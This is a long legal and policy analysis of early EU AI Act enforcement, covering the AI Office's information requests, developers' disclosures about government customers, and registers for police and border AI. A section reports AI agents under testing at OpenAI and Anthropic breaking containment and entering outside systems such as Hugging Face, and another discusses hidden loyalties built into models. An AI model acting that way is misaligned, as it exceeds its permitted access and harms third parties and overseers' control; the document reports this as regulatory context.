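The Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, did not find them simple. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler had seen the Office's approach before August at first hand and describes it as very cooperative. He inferred from the requests that the Office now expected providers to have their documents ready.

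Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv two days later. She did not name the companies, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. Other providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. She listed several subjects:

- how developers stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
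- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The Commission also asked more than 30 developers how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

Reuters gives a slightly different account. According to its report in Dunya News, based on an interview with Virkkunen on 9 October, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and security in August and about copyright only later. Euractiv's account is more likely to be right because it appeared in the same week and explains how the Commission chose the 30 companies. Virkkunen also told Reuters that Chinese developers had received requests and that she was assessing the replies.

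On the same day she opened the special meeting of the Scientific Panel. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that, according to Virkkunen, the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she summarised the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", again without naming a company.

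The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for firms that build on a model to report its provider, according to Mätzler. The whistleblower tool may be more useful to a monitor than the requests, because an employee can report something that officials would not have thought to ask about.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to details of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), both companies had given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal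 requests.

The Commission confirmed the inquiries in November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Panel had contributed questions to the requests since its meeting on 9 October. The Office asked the two companies about every instance of their models breaching containment, any effects on the EU, and any changes to their risk assessments and security practices. Since Euronews knew of the requests by 14 October, officials either added the Panel's questions within five days or sent more than one set.

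The question about all such instances goes further than the duty to report. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether it had to. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, and the intrusion arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the Panel told Virkkunen they worried that many incidents go unreported.

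Journalists call these cases investigations, which is accurate in the ordinary sense of the word, but legally they appear to be at an early stage. The Commission's account of 25 November mentions requests for information. Neither it nor press reports of the inquiries mention formal proceedings, an evaluation, a fine or a closure. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the Board discussed AI incidents on 18 November but does not mention a planned evaluation. This is only weak evidence that the Office is not preparing an evaluation, because a short news item could easily leave out a confidential consultation.

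### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The companies could argue that the AI Act did not apply to the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Euronews, both incidents happened during testing of models that were not yet on the EU market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees with the companies on this point. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said lawmakers had not foreseen that agents might escape during a test, and he thought it a stretch to treat such an escape as putting an agent into service.

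An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official considers the Act enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Virkkunen went further, telling Reuters that the Act covers the entire lifecycle of AI models, which is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to enforce during testing.

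The Commission has a reasonable case that Article 2(8)'s exemption for testing ends when an agent escapes, because a break-in at another company is not part of a test in any normal sense. The article also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, although lawmakers were probably thinking of planned trials.

Scannell's position is stronger on the next step, which is to identify a duty that the developer had breached. The Commission would need to do this even without the exemption. The duties in Chapter V fall on providers that place a model on the market, and nobody is supplying the model to anyone when an agent breaks into a stranger's server. The official's test was whether there is an effect on the EU market, but the Act's definition of placing on the market does not include such an effect.

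The Office may not need to win this argument to get answers, because OpenAI and Anthropic offer other advanced models in the EU. Officials can ask how the companies protect those models and assess their risks. Questions about what the companies changed after the incidents fit this approach well. The question about every breach of containment is easier to challenge, because it also covers models the companies have never released. If a company refused to answer and the Commission fined it, the EU's courts could decide how far the exemption extends.

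The outcome would also matter for detecting hidden loyalties, which someone would build into a model during development. On Scannell's reading, the Office could look for one only after the model's release. It could not examine a model that a developer used only internally, however powerful it was. The official's reading would not help much, since it applies only when a model escapes and affects the EU market, and a model that quietly served its owners would do neither.

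### Four months of enforcement

Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had campaigned for active enforcement, as expecting the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had already complained of Europe's "silence" about the Hugging Face incident.

The Commission sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began, despite American pressure, and then questioned two leading American developers about specific incidents. It was also prepared to interpret an exemption narrowly when a company might rely on it. It might not be as firm about the national-security exclusion, where governments would oppose it and could cite the treaty.

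After four months, it is too early to conclude much from the absence of a fine. Christoph compares the Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act. The largest platforms' duties under that law began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its case against X four months later, but none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. After four months, the AI Office had sent requests but had announced no proceedings. The Office may be a little slower, but the Digital Services Act team was larger and had people with years of experience in competition cases.

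The Office's capacity is harder to judge. Its staff read the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic closely enough to find them inadequate. The Panel has helped write questions, which suggests that outside experts can make up for some of the missing staff. But sending questions is the least demanding of the Office's powers, and in October, more than six weeks after the first requests, Virkkunen was still assessing the replies. Testing an advanced model with access to its weights would need specialists whom the Office has struggled to recruit, and the Office has not announced any such evaluation.

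The public knows about the requests only from a commissioner's speeches and interviews, a lawyer for providers, press reports and a few sentences on the Commission's website. The Commission has not published the questions or the answers, so outsiders cannot check how well the requests worked, including whether a developer left something out or whether officials noticed.

None of the topics reported so far concerns a government's use of AI. The closest is how developers monitor the use of their models after release. A developer might mention public authorities in its answer if it knows which of its customers are public authorities and how they use the model.

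## What developers' disclosures could reveal about government customers

The AI Office can question the companies that supply a ministry's AI models, though it has little power to question the ministry itself about its use of AI. What it learns from these developers depends on what they must document, what they know about their customers and what secrecy rules allow them to disclose.

Nobody has reported a request from the AI Office about government customers, so any account of what it could ask about them is inferred from the law and the Code of Practice.

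### What developers must write down

Annex XI of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires every provider's technical file to include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable-use policy, the methods of distribution and the licence. It does not require the file to name customers. An acceptable-use policy might show that a developer forbids mass surveillance or makes an exception for government agencies, but not which agencies are customers.

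Providers of models with systemic risk have further obligations under Article 55. Most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) commits signatories to send the Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. For their most capable models, they must normally update the report at least every six months.

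The Model Report covers how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", which versions are on the market or in use, and how their safeguards differ. The developer must set out which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. If a government receives a version that refuses less than the public one, the developer ought to mention it in the report. A developer that openly gave one office-holder's instructions priority would have to include that too, but one that built in such a loyalty secretly would leave it out.

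A second document, the Safety and Security Framework, sets out the developer's general procedures for managing risk. In it, signatories must describe whether and how outside actors, "including governments", influence their decisions to develop, release or use a model. This requirement doesn't cover purchases, but the answer would still interest a monitor, because a government that can persuade a developer to withhold a model from everyone else has gained the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

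After release, signatories must keep gathering information about a model's capabilities and effects. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, searching public forums, analyzing logs in ways that preserve privacy, and keeping records of customers who broke the rules of use. Developers can do all of this without distinguishing public-sector customers from private ones.

Only the duty to report serious incidents might require a developer to report a particular government's conduct, because these incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code, a developer normally has 15 days to report such a breach once it knows that its model was involved, and it must look for incidents in sources such as press and police reports. If a newspaper revealed that a welfare ministry had used a commercial model to single out claimants by ethnic origin, in breach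 of EU discrimination law, the developer would arguably have to report this to the Office, although the Office would already have learned of it from the newspaper.

Incident reports are much less likely to reveal a government that is slowly entrenching itself. Schwab and colleagues cite earlier research which found that neither the AI Act nor California's frontier-model law provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, or requires near misses to be reported. The Code goes slightly further, since a report on a serious incident should include connected patterns, such as data on near misses, but a serious incident must still happen first. A ministry that uses a model to delay a few hundred opponents' permits might never cause one. Where a use falls outside EU law altogether, there may be no EU obligation for it to breach.

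### Is concentrated power a systemic risk?

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the firms and users that build on the model.

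A hidden loyalty in a widely sold model would fit this definition, because every product built on the model could inherit it. A ministry's use of a model to rank its critics probably would not, because the harm does not spread to the model's other users.

Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risks, including negative effects on democratic processes, as well as disinformation and privacy breaches that threaten democratic values and human rights. It does not mention a government, or anyone else, using a model to gather power.

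The Code has two lists. Appendix 1.1 gives types of risk that signatories must consider, with examples that include harm to democratic processes, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Concentration of power is among the appendix's examples too. Appendix 1.4 is much shorter and names the four risks that every signatory must assess, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists:

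- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

For each of the four risks on the shorter list, a developer must define measurable risk levels and compare its model with them. For a risk on the longer list, the developer first decides for itself whether the risk could stem from its model and be systemic. If it decides that concentration of power does not qualify, it need not analyse that risk further. It must still describe in the Model Report how it identified its risks, so the Office could at least ask why it dropped this one.

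The four mandatory risks cover part of the problem. An assessment of harmful manipulation might show that a model could help a ruling party mislead voters, and an assessment of cyber offence might show that it could break into an opponent's phone. Both assess what the model can do but not who has access to it. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop a model, so it doesn't cover a model that obeys a would-be dictator.

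Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) made a related criticism in *Mind the Gap* before the Code existed, arguing that policymakers, mainly in the United States, had concentrated on hypothetical weapons of mass destruction and neglected uses that armies were already pursuing, namely intelligence, surveillance and target selection. In their view, the personal data in commercial models' training sets makes them useful for surveillance. The Code's shorter list is open to the same objection because it names nuclear threats but not surveillance.

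Developers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent, but no comparable test shows whether a model will concentrate power, because that depends on who gets it and who does not. Although this is a reasonable defence of the shorter list, the list should still cover the subject by asking developers about customers and access as well as test results.

The list could change when the Office reviews the Code, which it will do at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But signatories would decide whether to sign the new version, and they may withdraw at any time, so the Office could not simply impose a fifth mandatory risk on them.

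### Would a question about government use have a legal purpose?

A request must serve to check the developer's own compliance. A demand for a list of every ministry that uses a model would probably fail, because no duty in the Act depends on such a list.

Officials would have a better chance with a narrower question. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the development or use of their models. Officials could therefore ask how a developer assessed the risk to democratic processes, and what it knew at the time about how public authorities were using its model. They could also ask whether any customer has a version with weaker safeguards, and why. That question has an even firmer basis, because signatories already have to describe the versions of their models and how they differ.

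This reasoning applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers of other models have duties under Article 53, but officials probably would not need to know about government customers to check a technical file or a copyright policy.

National authorities offer another route. If a market surveillance authority is examining a high-risk police system and cannot get the information it needs about the model inside it, Article 75(3) allows it to ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The legal purpose of the request is clear because it arises from an investigation of a particular public authority, and the Office would also learn from it that the system exists. But the national authority has to start the inquiry, and the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

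### Three ways for a ministry to run a model

In a **hosted service**, the model runs on the supplier's computers, so every request from the ministry passes through them. The supplier knows who holds the account, which product they use and how heavily, and may have filters that flag forbidden uses. But the contract may prevent it from reading or storing what officials type, and an intermediary can hide the customer from the developer. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026) describes a Franco-German plan for the French developer Mistral AI and the German software company SAP to supply AI to public administrations between 2026 and 2030. If SAP ran such a service itself, Mistral might see only SAP's traffic.

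Even full logs can mislead, because they may not show the purpose of a request. An official who asks for a summary of 500 letters could be handling complaints or looking for troublemakers. For high-risk systems used by the police, the law also limits what a supplier has to collect. Recital 155, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes the police's sensitive operational data from suppliers' monitoring after sale, and that data would include much of what a monitor would want to know.

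**A version for government only.** The best-documented European example is Mistral's work for the French armed forces ministry. In March 2025 the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, according to the Ministère des Armées. A three-year framework agreement followed, and the ministry gave formal notice of it on 16 December 2025, according to the defence news site Army Recognition. The agreement lets the armed forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the national aerospace research office use Mistral's models, software and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

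Marchandon reported for Reuters that Mistral said it would deploy its products on "France's own infrastructure" and fine-tune models, which means training finished models further for a particular purpose. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (April 2026) listed joint research on robotics, automation, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data. The public therefore knows who the customer is, which bodies are covered and roughly what the research is about, but not which models the forces run or what they use them for.

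Mistral must know more than that, at least about the models it adapts. It might have to tell the Office, depending on whether the AI Act covers a version made only for a defence customer and whether the underlying model carries systemic risk. Neither point is settled. Schwab and colleagues place Mistral's models below 10^26 training operations, the threshold in California's law. The AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25, so a model could be below the Californian threshold and still fall under Article 55.

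If both answers were yes, the Model Report should describe the military version and its safeguards. However, the Code allows signatories to redact the report where national security laws that bind them require it. The clause is not limited to the laws of EU states, so an American developer could rely on American secrecy law. Signatories must still give the Office the Framework unredacted. An official who saw a redaction in the Model Report would know that information had been withheld and could ask about it.

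Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run. A ministry that runs a model on its own computers needs no account or contract, and its requests stay on those computers. The developer can count downloads and search public forums for signs of use, but it will not learn that an interior ministry has connected the model to a police database. The Code allows for this by requiring signatories to describe how others build their model into products only "insofar as" they are aware of it.

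Several companies known for open weights have also stayed outside the Code. Mistral had signed it by January 2026, but Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their signatures would have made little difference to monitoring government use, because the Office cannot obtain information that the developer does not have. Open weights would therefore suit a government that wanted to hide its use of AI from European regulators.

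| How the ministry runs the model | What the developer probably knows | What the Office could probably obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The customer, the product and the amount of use; sometimes the content | General information on public customers and misuse |
| Government-only version on the ministry's computers | The customer, the version and its safeguards; little about daily use | A description of the version, if the Act covers it and secrecy law allows it |
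| Open weights | Download figures | Nothing about the ministry |

The middle and right-hand columns are inferences, since the Office has not publicly tested any of these cases. They also show why the French arrangement is hard to monitor. The ministry runs a special version on its own computers, so Mistral can know what it delivered without knowing what the ministry then did with it.

### Secrecy rules

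Article 78 of the AI Act mainly restricts what the Office may do with information after receiving it. Everyone who applies the Act must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain to protect, among other things, trade secrets, "public and national security interests" and classified information. The authorities may request only data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. The deletion rule suits individual inspections better than long-term monitoring, which would benefit from keeping data to compare over many years.

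Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use. If national authorities have shared information about such a system in confidence, and disclosing it would endanger public and national security, the recipient must first consult both the authority that supplied it and the agency that uses the system, though neither can veto the disclosure. Authorities may not include sensitive operational data in these exchanges. When a police force or an immigration or asylum authority builds a system itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only security-cleared staff of the responsible supervisory authority may see it.

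Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU can keep information from reaching the Office, because no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. The article also lets states take measures on arms production and trade that are necessary to protect those interests, so it often comes up in disputes over defence procurement.

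A recent French declaration could support such an argument. On 19 June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest, according to the Ministère des Armées press release *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The stated aim was to speed up purchases, in some cases from months to weeks, through exceptional procedures that EU law allows. The press release does not mention Article 346 or the AI Office, but its wording closely matches the treaty's. French lawyers would very likely cite the declaration in a dispute over information.

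The declaration has limits. The ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. That definition would cover a targeting system but perhaps not an assistant that drafts staff memos, although Vautrin also said the decision was important for intelligence. In *Commission v Finland* (2009), a case about customs duties on military equipment, the Court of Justice also held that a state cannot invoke Article 346 merely by mentioning security and must prove that it needs the exemption to protect its essential interests.

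Article 346 also protects states, whereas the Office would be questioning a company. A government that wanted to block the answer would probably have to use national secrecy law to forbid the company to reply, then cite Article 346 to defend that order. The company would face a fine from the Commission for staying silent or prosecution at home for answering. Most executives would presumably obey the government, because it could imprison them, and leave it to litigate the dispute with the Commission.

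Secrecy clauses in contracts are a weaker barrier, because a company and a ministry cannot cancel a duty under EU law by private agreement. But a clause might oblige the company to warn the ministry before answering the Office, which would give the government time to classify the material. The clause would also discourage the company from volunteering information, and the Office relies heavily on voluntary answers.

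### What could still become public

Aggregate figures would avoid many of these difficulties. The Office could ask developers how many public authorities use their models in each member state, broken down into civilian, police and defence customers, and how many of those authorities have a version with fewer safeguards. It could then publish totals across all developers. Under the Act, the Commission already considers the number of users when it decides whether a model has systemic risk, and it presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

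No rule requires developers to report such figures on public authorities, and the Office has not announced a plan to collect them. A total of one defence customer in a small country would identify that customer. The figures would also omit ministries that run open-weight models, and they would show only that a government has a tool. Still, a sudden rise in police customers in one country, or a special version that only one government receives, would give journalists and members of parliament a place to start asking questions.

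Developers' public summaries might also reveal how governments influence their decisions. Under the Code, signatories publish a shortened Framework where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the shortened version could include the passage on government influence. But signatories may remove commercially sensitive details, and they initially decide what the public needs to know.

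Whistleblowers could reveal far more than figures, because an engineer who adapts a model for an interior ministry may know exactly what the ministry wants from it. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the Code treats not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities as a sign of a healthy company. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time. This protection matters because the Office might have to keep a whistleblower's report confidential.

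The protection is weakest in national-security cases, where a monitor would need it most. The whistleblower directive does not override national rules on classified information, and it leaves national security to the member states. To be protected, the engineer would also have to report a breach of the Act, and there may be none if the ministry's use falls under the national-security exclusion, however alarming that use is.

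### Is this still product safety?

Many governments would object that such questions turn a product-safety law into a means of political supervision. The EU gave the Commission powers over companies that sell models, and governments accepted the Act on the understanding that it did not cover their security work. If the Office used developers to find out what ministries do, it would be getting around a limit the legislators had set. The Office could also end up knowing less than before, because ministries might switch to open-weight models or demand stricter secrecy from suppliers.

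The objection is convincing against a general demand for customer lists, but it should not rule out every question that mentions a government. Article 1 of the Act includes democracy and the rule of law among the things it protects, and Article 55 makes developers responsible for assessing risks from the use of their models. Selling a police ministry a model with fewer safeguards is a developer's decision about its own product, so the Office can ask how the developer assessed the risks without judging the ministry.

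The Office's request would be easiest to defend if it asked every provider of a model with systemic risk the same question, covered both public and private customers, and sought no operational details. Regular public reporting on government customers would inform the public rather than help the Office assess any one developer's compliance. The Parliament and the Council would therefore probably have to create that duty by law, and the governments concerned would have a vote in the Council.

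## Police and border AI in registers and official reports

A police force that uses AI knows much more about that use than the company that made the model. The AI Act requires public authorities to declare some of their systems in an EU database and in reports to supervisors. These records cover AI for policing, border control and the courts, which the Act regulates unless the use is exclusively for national security.

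### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act lists most high-risk uses in Annex III, which has eight areas. The four that matter most for state power are biometrics, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

The law-enforcement area covers AI that estimates someone's risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one, acts as a lie detector, assesses the reliability of evidence, or profiles people during an investigation. The European Commission's page of examples, *Law Enforcement*, includes a score for the likelihood that a detained young person will reoffend, and software that monitors online posts and flags users for possible extremist affiliation.

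The European Commission lists four high-risk uses of AI in migration: lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers, help with deciding asylum and visa applications, and identifying people by means other than checking their travel documents. For the courts, the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the example of AI that helps prepare judicial decisions. The same area of Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote.

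The Commission leaves many police tools off the list, including maps that predict where burglaries will happen, number-plate readers, and camera software that detects running or raised arms without identifying anyone. It also leaves out a tool that links crimes into series, even if the tool analyses suspects' physical traits and social background, because its forecasts are not about a particular person.

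The Commission acknowledges that police could later use number-plate data to reconstruct people's travel patterns. A government could use a number-plate reader to find out who had driven to an opposition rally, and nobody would have to register the system. However, the Commission's examples do not bind the courts.

A provider can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk. *Automating Authority*, an April 2025 report by the London-based civil-liberties group Statewatch, explains that the system must not pose a significant risk of harm and must perform only a minor task, such as preparing material for a human assessment. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The Commission's examples of listed systems that are not high-risk include software that sorts prior convictions into a case file for an officer. The provider must still document its reasoning and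 register the system, whereas a number-plate reader needs no entry.

Statewatch criticises the Act for letting providers of police and migration systems check their own compliance. The criticism is accurate, but the same rule applies to most other areas of Annex III, including employment and education. The Act provides for outside checks mainly in biometrics, and even there providers that follow the official technical standards can usually choose to do the check themselves.

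### Who supervises police, border and court systems

The European Commission's *Article 74* requires each member state to entrust this supervision to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same legal conditions. Supervisors have a right to the provider's full documentation and training data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They may not interfere with judicial work.

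Statewatch accepts that data protection authorities may be a sensible choice, since they already oversee how police handle personal data, but it is concerned about their funding. It cites a 2021 study by the European Data Protection Board, the authorities' joint body, which found that 80 per cent of them had too little funding for their existing tasks. That figure is old, but the AI Act has since given many of these authorities more work.

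The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarifies that a national body that enforces fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body that suspected a police risk score of ethnic bias could therefore get the documents without relying on the police to hand them over voluntarily.

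### The AI Office's share after the Omnibus

The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, and over those built by the developer of the underlying model or a firm in its group. For systems from the model's developer or its group, there are four exceptions:

- systems related to products that other EU safety laws already cover
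- systems for critical infrastructure
- systems "provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions", in so far as they fall under Article 74(6)
- systems for the administration of justice

The police exception depends on who provides the system, not who uses it. If a model developer sells police forces its own software for flagging extremist posts, the Office supervises the developer for that product, even if only police forces buy it. The exception would matter only if a police force developed both a system and the general-purpose model inside it, which few forces could do.

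The exception for justice depends on the system's purpose, so national authorities supervise an AI research tool for judges no matter who made it. The exception does not cover AI for influencing votes, so if a model developer built a campaign tool of that kind on its own model, the Office would supervise the developer. This may be one of the most useful parts of Article 75 for a monitor concerned with how governments stay in power.

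The wording of the police exception is puzzling because it refers to Article 74(6), which concerns only financial institutions, while Article 74(8) deals with police and border systems. If the reference limited the whole exception, the words about police and border authorities would have no effect. The reference more plausibly limits only the part about financial institutions, but a police force and the Office could disagree until a court decided.

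In Recital 31, the European Union notes that the Commission already has exclusive powers over general-purpose models and argues that putting the Office in charge of the systems linked to them should make supervision more coherent. It also says that national authorities should remain responsible in certain cases, "in particular where there is specific sectoral supervision". The recital gives no separate reason for the police, border or justice exceptions and does not mention operational secrecy.

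For the systems it supervises, the Office can demand information, enter a company's premises and order access to the system. It must publish the parties' names and the main content of any decision that finds a breach or makes a company's commitments binding. The public could therefore learn more from a decision about a police product than from any register entry. But the Office may use the information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, which would rule out using it for a general survey of how governments use AI.

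### What goes into the EU database

Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers to register themselves and their high-risk systems before putting them on the market or into service. Public authorities must register as users of a system before they start using it. Article 71 puts the Commission in charge of the database and makes most of it public, searchable and machine-readable. A court that used AI to research case law would appear in the public section.

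Biometric, police, migration and border systems are recorded in a closed section of the register, with fewer details. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the information that their providers and users can leave out.

| Information about a high-risk system | Public section | Closed section |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, name, purpose, status and countries | Yes | Yes |
| Public authority that uses it | Yes | Yes |
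| Data it uses and how it works | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No |
| Summaries of the user's impact assessments | Yes | No |

Only the Commission and the supervisors of police, border and justice systems may read the closed section. A recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces limits national authorities to their own country's entries, so only the Commission can compare registered police AI across the whole EU. Its AI Office could notice, for example, that five interior ministries had registered the same risk-scoring product within a year.

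This is the closest the Act comes to letting the Office monitor governments' use of AI. But the Office would learn only that the ministries had the product, not how many people they had scored or what happened to those people. Neither article requires the Commission to publish totals from the closed section. The Commission might be able to publish totals by country and type of use without a change in the law, since they would probably reveal little about individual investigations.

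The Omnibus also reduced the information providers must register when they decide that a listed system is not high-risk. They no longer have to summarise their reasons or name the countries where the system is available. The European Union presents this as a way to reduce costs and notes that national authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The public cannot ask for it, so people will see that a provider has judged its system not to be high-risk, but not why.

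Tests outside the laboratory are even less visible, because only supervisors and the Commission can see their register entries unless the provider agrees to publication. Statewatch objects that police may test AI on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The Act requires that these tests have no negative effect on the people involved and that testers delete the personal data afterwards, but people who don't know about a test can't check whether either condition was met.

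### Live face recognition and the annual reports

The Act's ban on live face recognition in public places has exceptions for certain victims, threats and suspects. The exception for suspects covers only listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the legal text reproduced by Osborne Clarke. Police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for.

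Lawful use should leave a series of records:

1. The member state passes a law that allows it and sends the rules to the Commission within 30 days.
2. The police force assesses the effects on fundamental rights and registers the system in the database.
3. A judge or independent authority authorises each use and limits the time, the area and the people sought.
4. The force notifies the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use.
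5. Both authorities report to the Commission every year.
6. The Commission publishes an annual report with aggregated figures.

In an emergency, police can start using the system before registering it or getting authorisation, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

The Commission's template for national reports must cover the number of authorisation decisions and their outcomes. Negotiators discussed a much broader plan in 2023, which included watch lists and error rates. If a country reports 50 requests and 49 approvals, its judges may have approved almost anything, or its police may have asked only in strong cases. One approval might cover a railway station for an hour and another a city centre for a week. Statewatch also notes that it is unclear what counts as a single "use".

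The published reports must not contain "sensitive operational data", which the Act defines as data about police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Statewatch asks who decides what falls under this definition. The answer matters more for the notifications police submit about each use, which must also omit such data, than for national totals. If a police force interpreted the term broadly, even its supervisory authority might learn little from the notifications.

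As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that any country had filed a report on live face recognition or that the Commission had published one. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a separate review of whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, helps explain why. In May 2026, countries were still designating their authorities, enforcement of the bans had not begun, and governments told the Commission that they had little practical experience.

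The absence of reports does not show that police have avoided the technology. A country whose police have notified no uses has nothing to report, and national reports might reach the Commission without being published. EU-wide figures may also leave out the Irish police, because Ireland has opted out of several of the Act's policing rules, including the ban on live face recognition.

These reports would mainly describe lawful use, since police who ignored the ban would be unlikely to notify anyone. Market surveillance authorities must also report to the Commission each year on any prohibited practices that occurred and the measures they took in response. Those annual reports might cover cases such as Hungary's use of face recognition against people at banned Pride marches. But an authority can report only what it has found, and Article 74 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

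The ban also covers only live recognition, which includes recognition after a short delay, to stop police from using brief delays to evade the ban. The Act classifies searching recorded footage for a face as high-risk but allows it. A government could therefore film a demonstration and identify the participants days later without breaching this ban, though data protection law would still apply.

### The dates and Statewatch's claim about 2031

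The European Union cited late technical standards as another reason for postponing the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The deadline is later for systems already on the market or in use by then, and for the EU's large migration and police databases.

| System | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| New type of high-risk system, from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Older type intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
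| Older type for private users only | Only if its design changes significantly |
| AI component of a large EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The databases include the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System and ETIAS. Police and border guards use the Schengen system to share alerts, and ETIAS is the planned system for authorising visa-free travel. According to Statewatch, the visa system and ETIAS will use algorithms to profile travellers as possible security, migration or health risks. The Omnibus left their deadline unchanged.

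In the press release *EU's secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, Statewatch claimed that high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities had a "total exemption" until at least 2031. That date is nearly right for the large EU databases, whose deadline is the last day of 2030, but the deadline for national authorities is about five months earlier. The claim is also wrong about new systems, which had to comply from August 2026 under the law at the time and must now comply from December 2027. The exemption is not total either, because the Act's bans have applied since February 2025. The full Statewatch report gives the two 2030 deadlines correctly.

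The Omnibus has nevertheless strengthened the criticism. Police forces now have 16 more months to adopt systems that benefit from the later deadline. The deadline also depends on when the provider first sold that type of system, not on when a force bought it. A force could therefore buy a product in 2029 that had been on the market since 2027. If the design had not changed, neither the force nor the supplier would have to meet the high-risk duties until August 2030.

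The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to register systems in the database, but it did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. Providers can therefore argue that they have nothing to register before December 2027. That argument fails for live face recognition, because the ban itself makes registration a condition of lawful use. Most police systems in use today may not appear in the database until 2030.

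### How much secrecy does police work need?

Statewatch describes the Act's special rules for police and migration authorities as a "silicon curtain". Chris Jones and Romain Lanneau, who wrote its report, regard the spread of AI in policing and border control as largely harmful. They accept that police may need to keep details of particular investigations secret, but argue that the public should know which methods police have so that it can debate them.

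Governments have a reasonable case for secrecy. EU data protection law already lets police delay or withhold information from people to avoid obstructing an investigation. Knowledge of a police method can also help suspects. A drug gang might switch phones, for example, if it learned that its local police had software for analysing the type it used. An independent authority can still read entries in the closed section and inspect the documentation.

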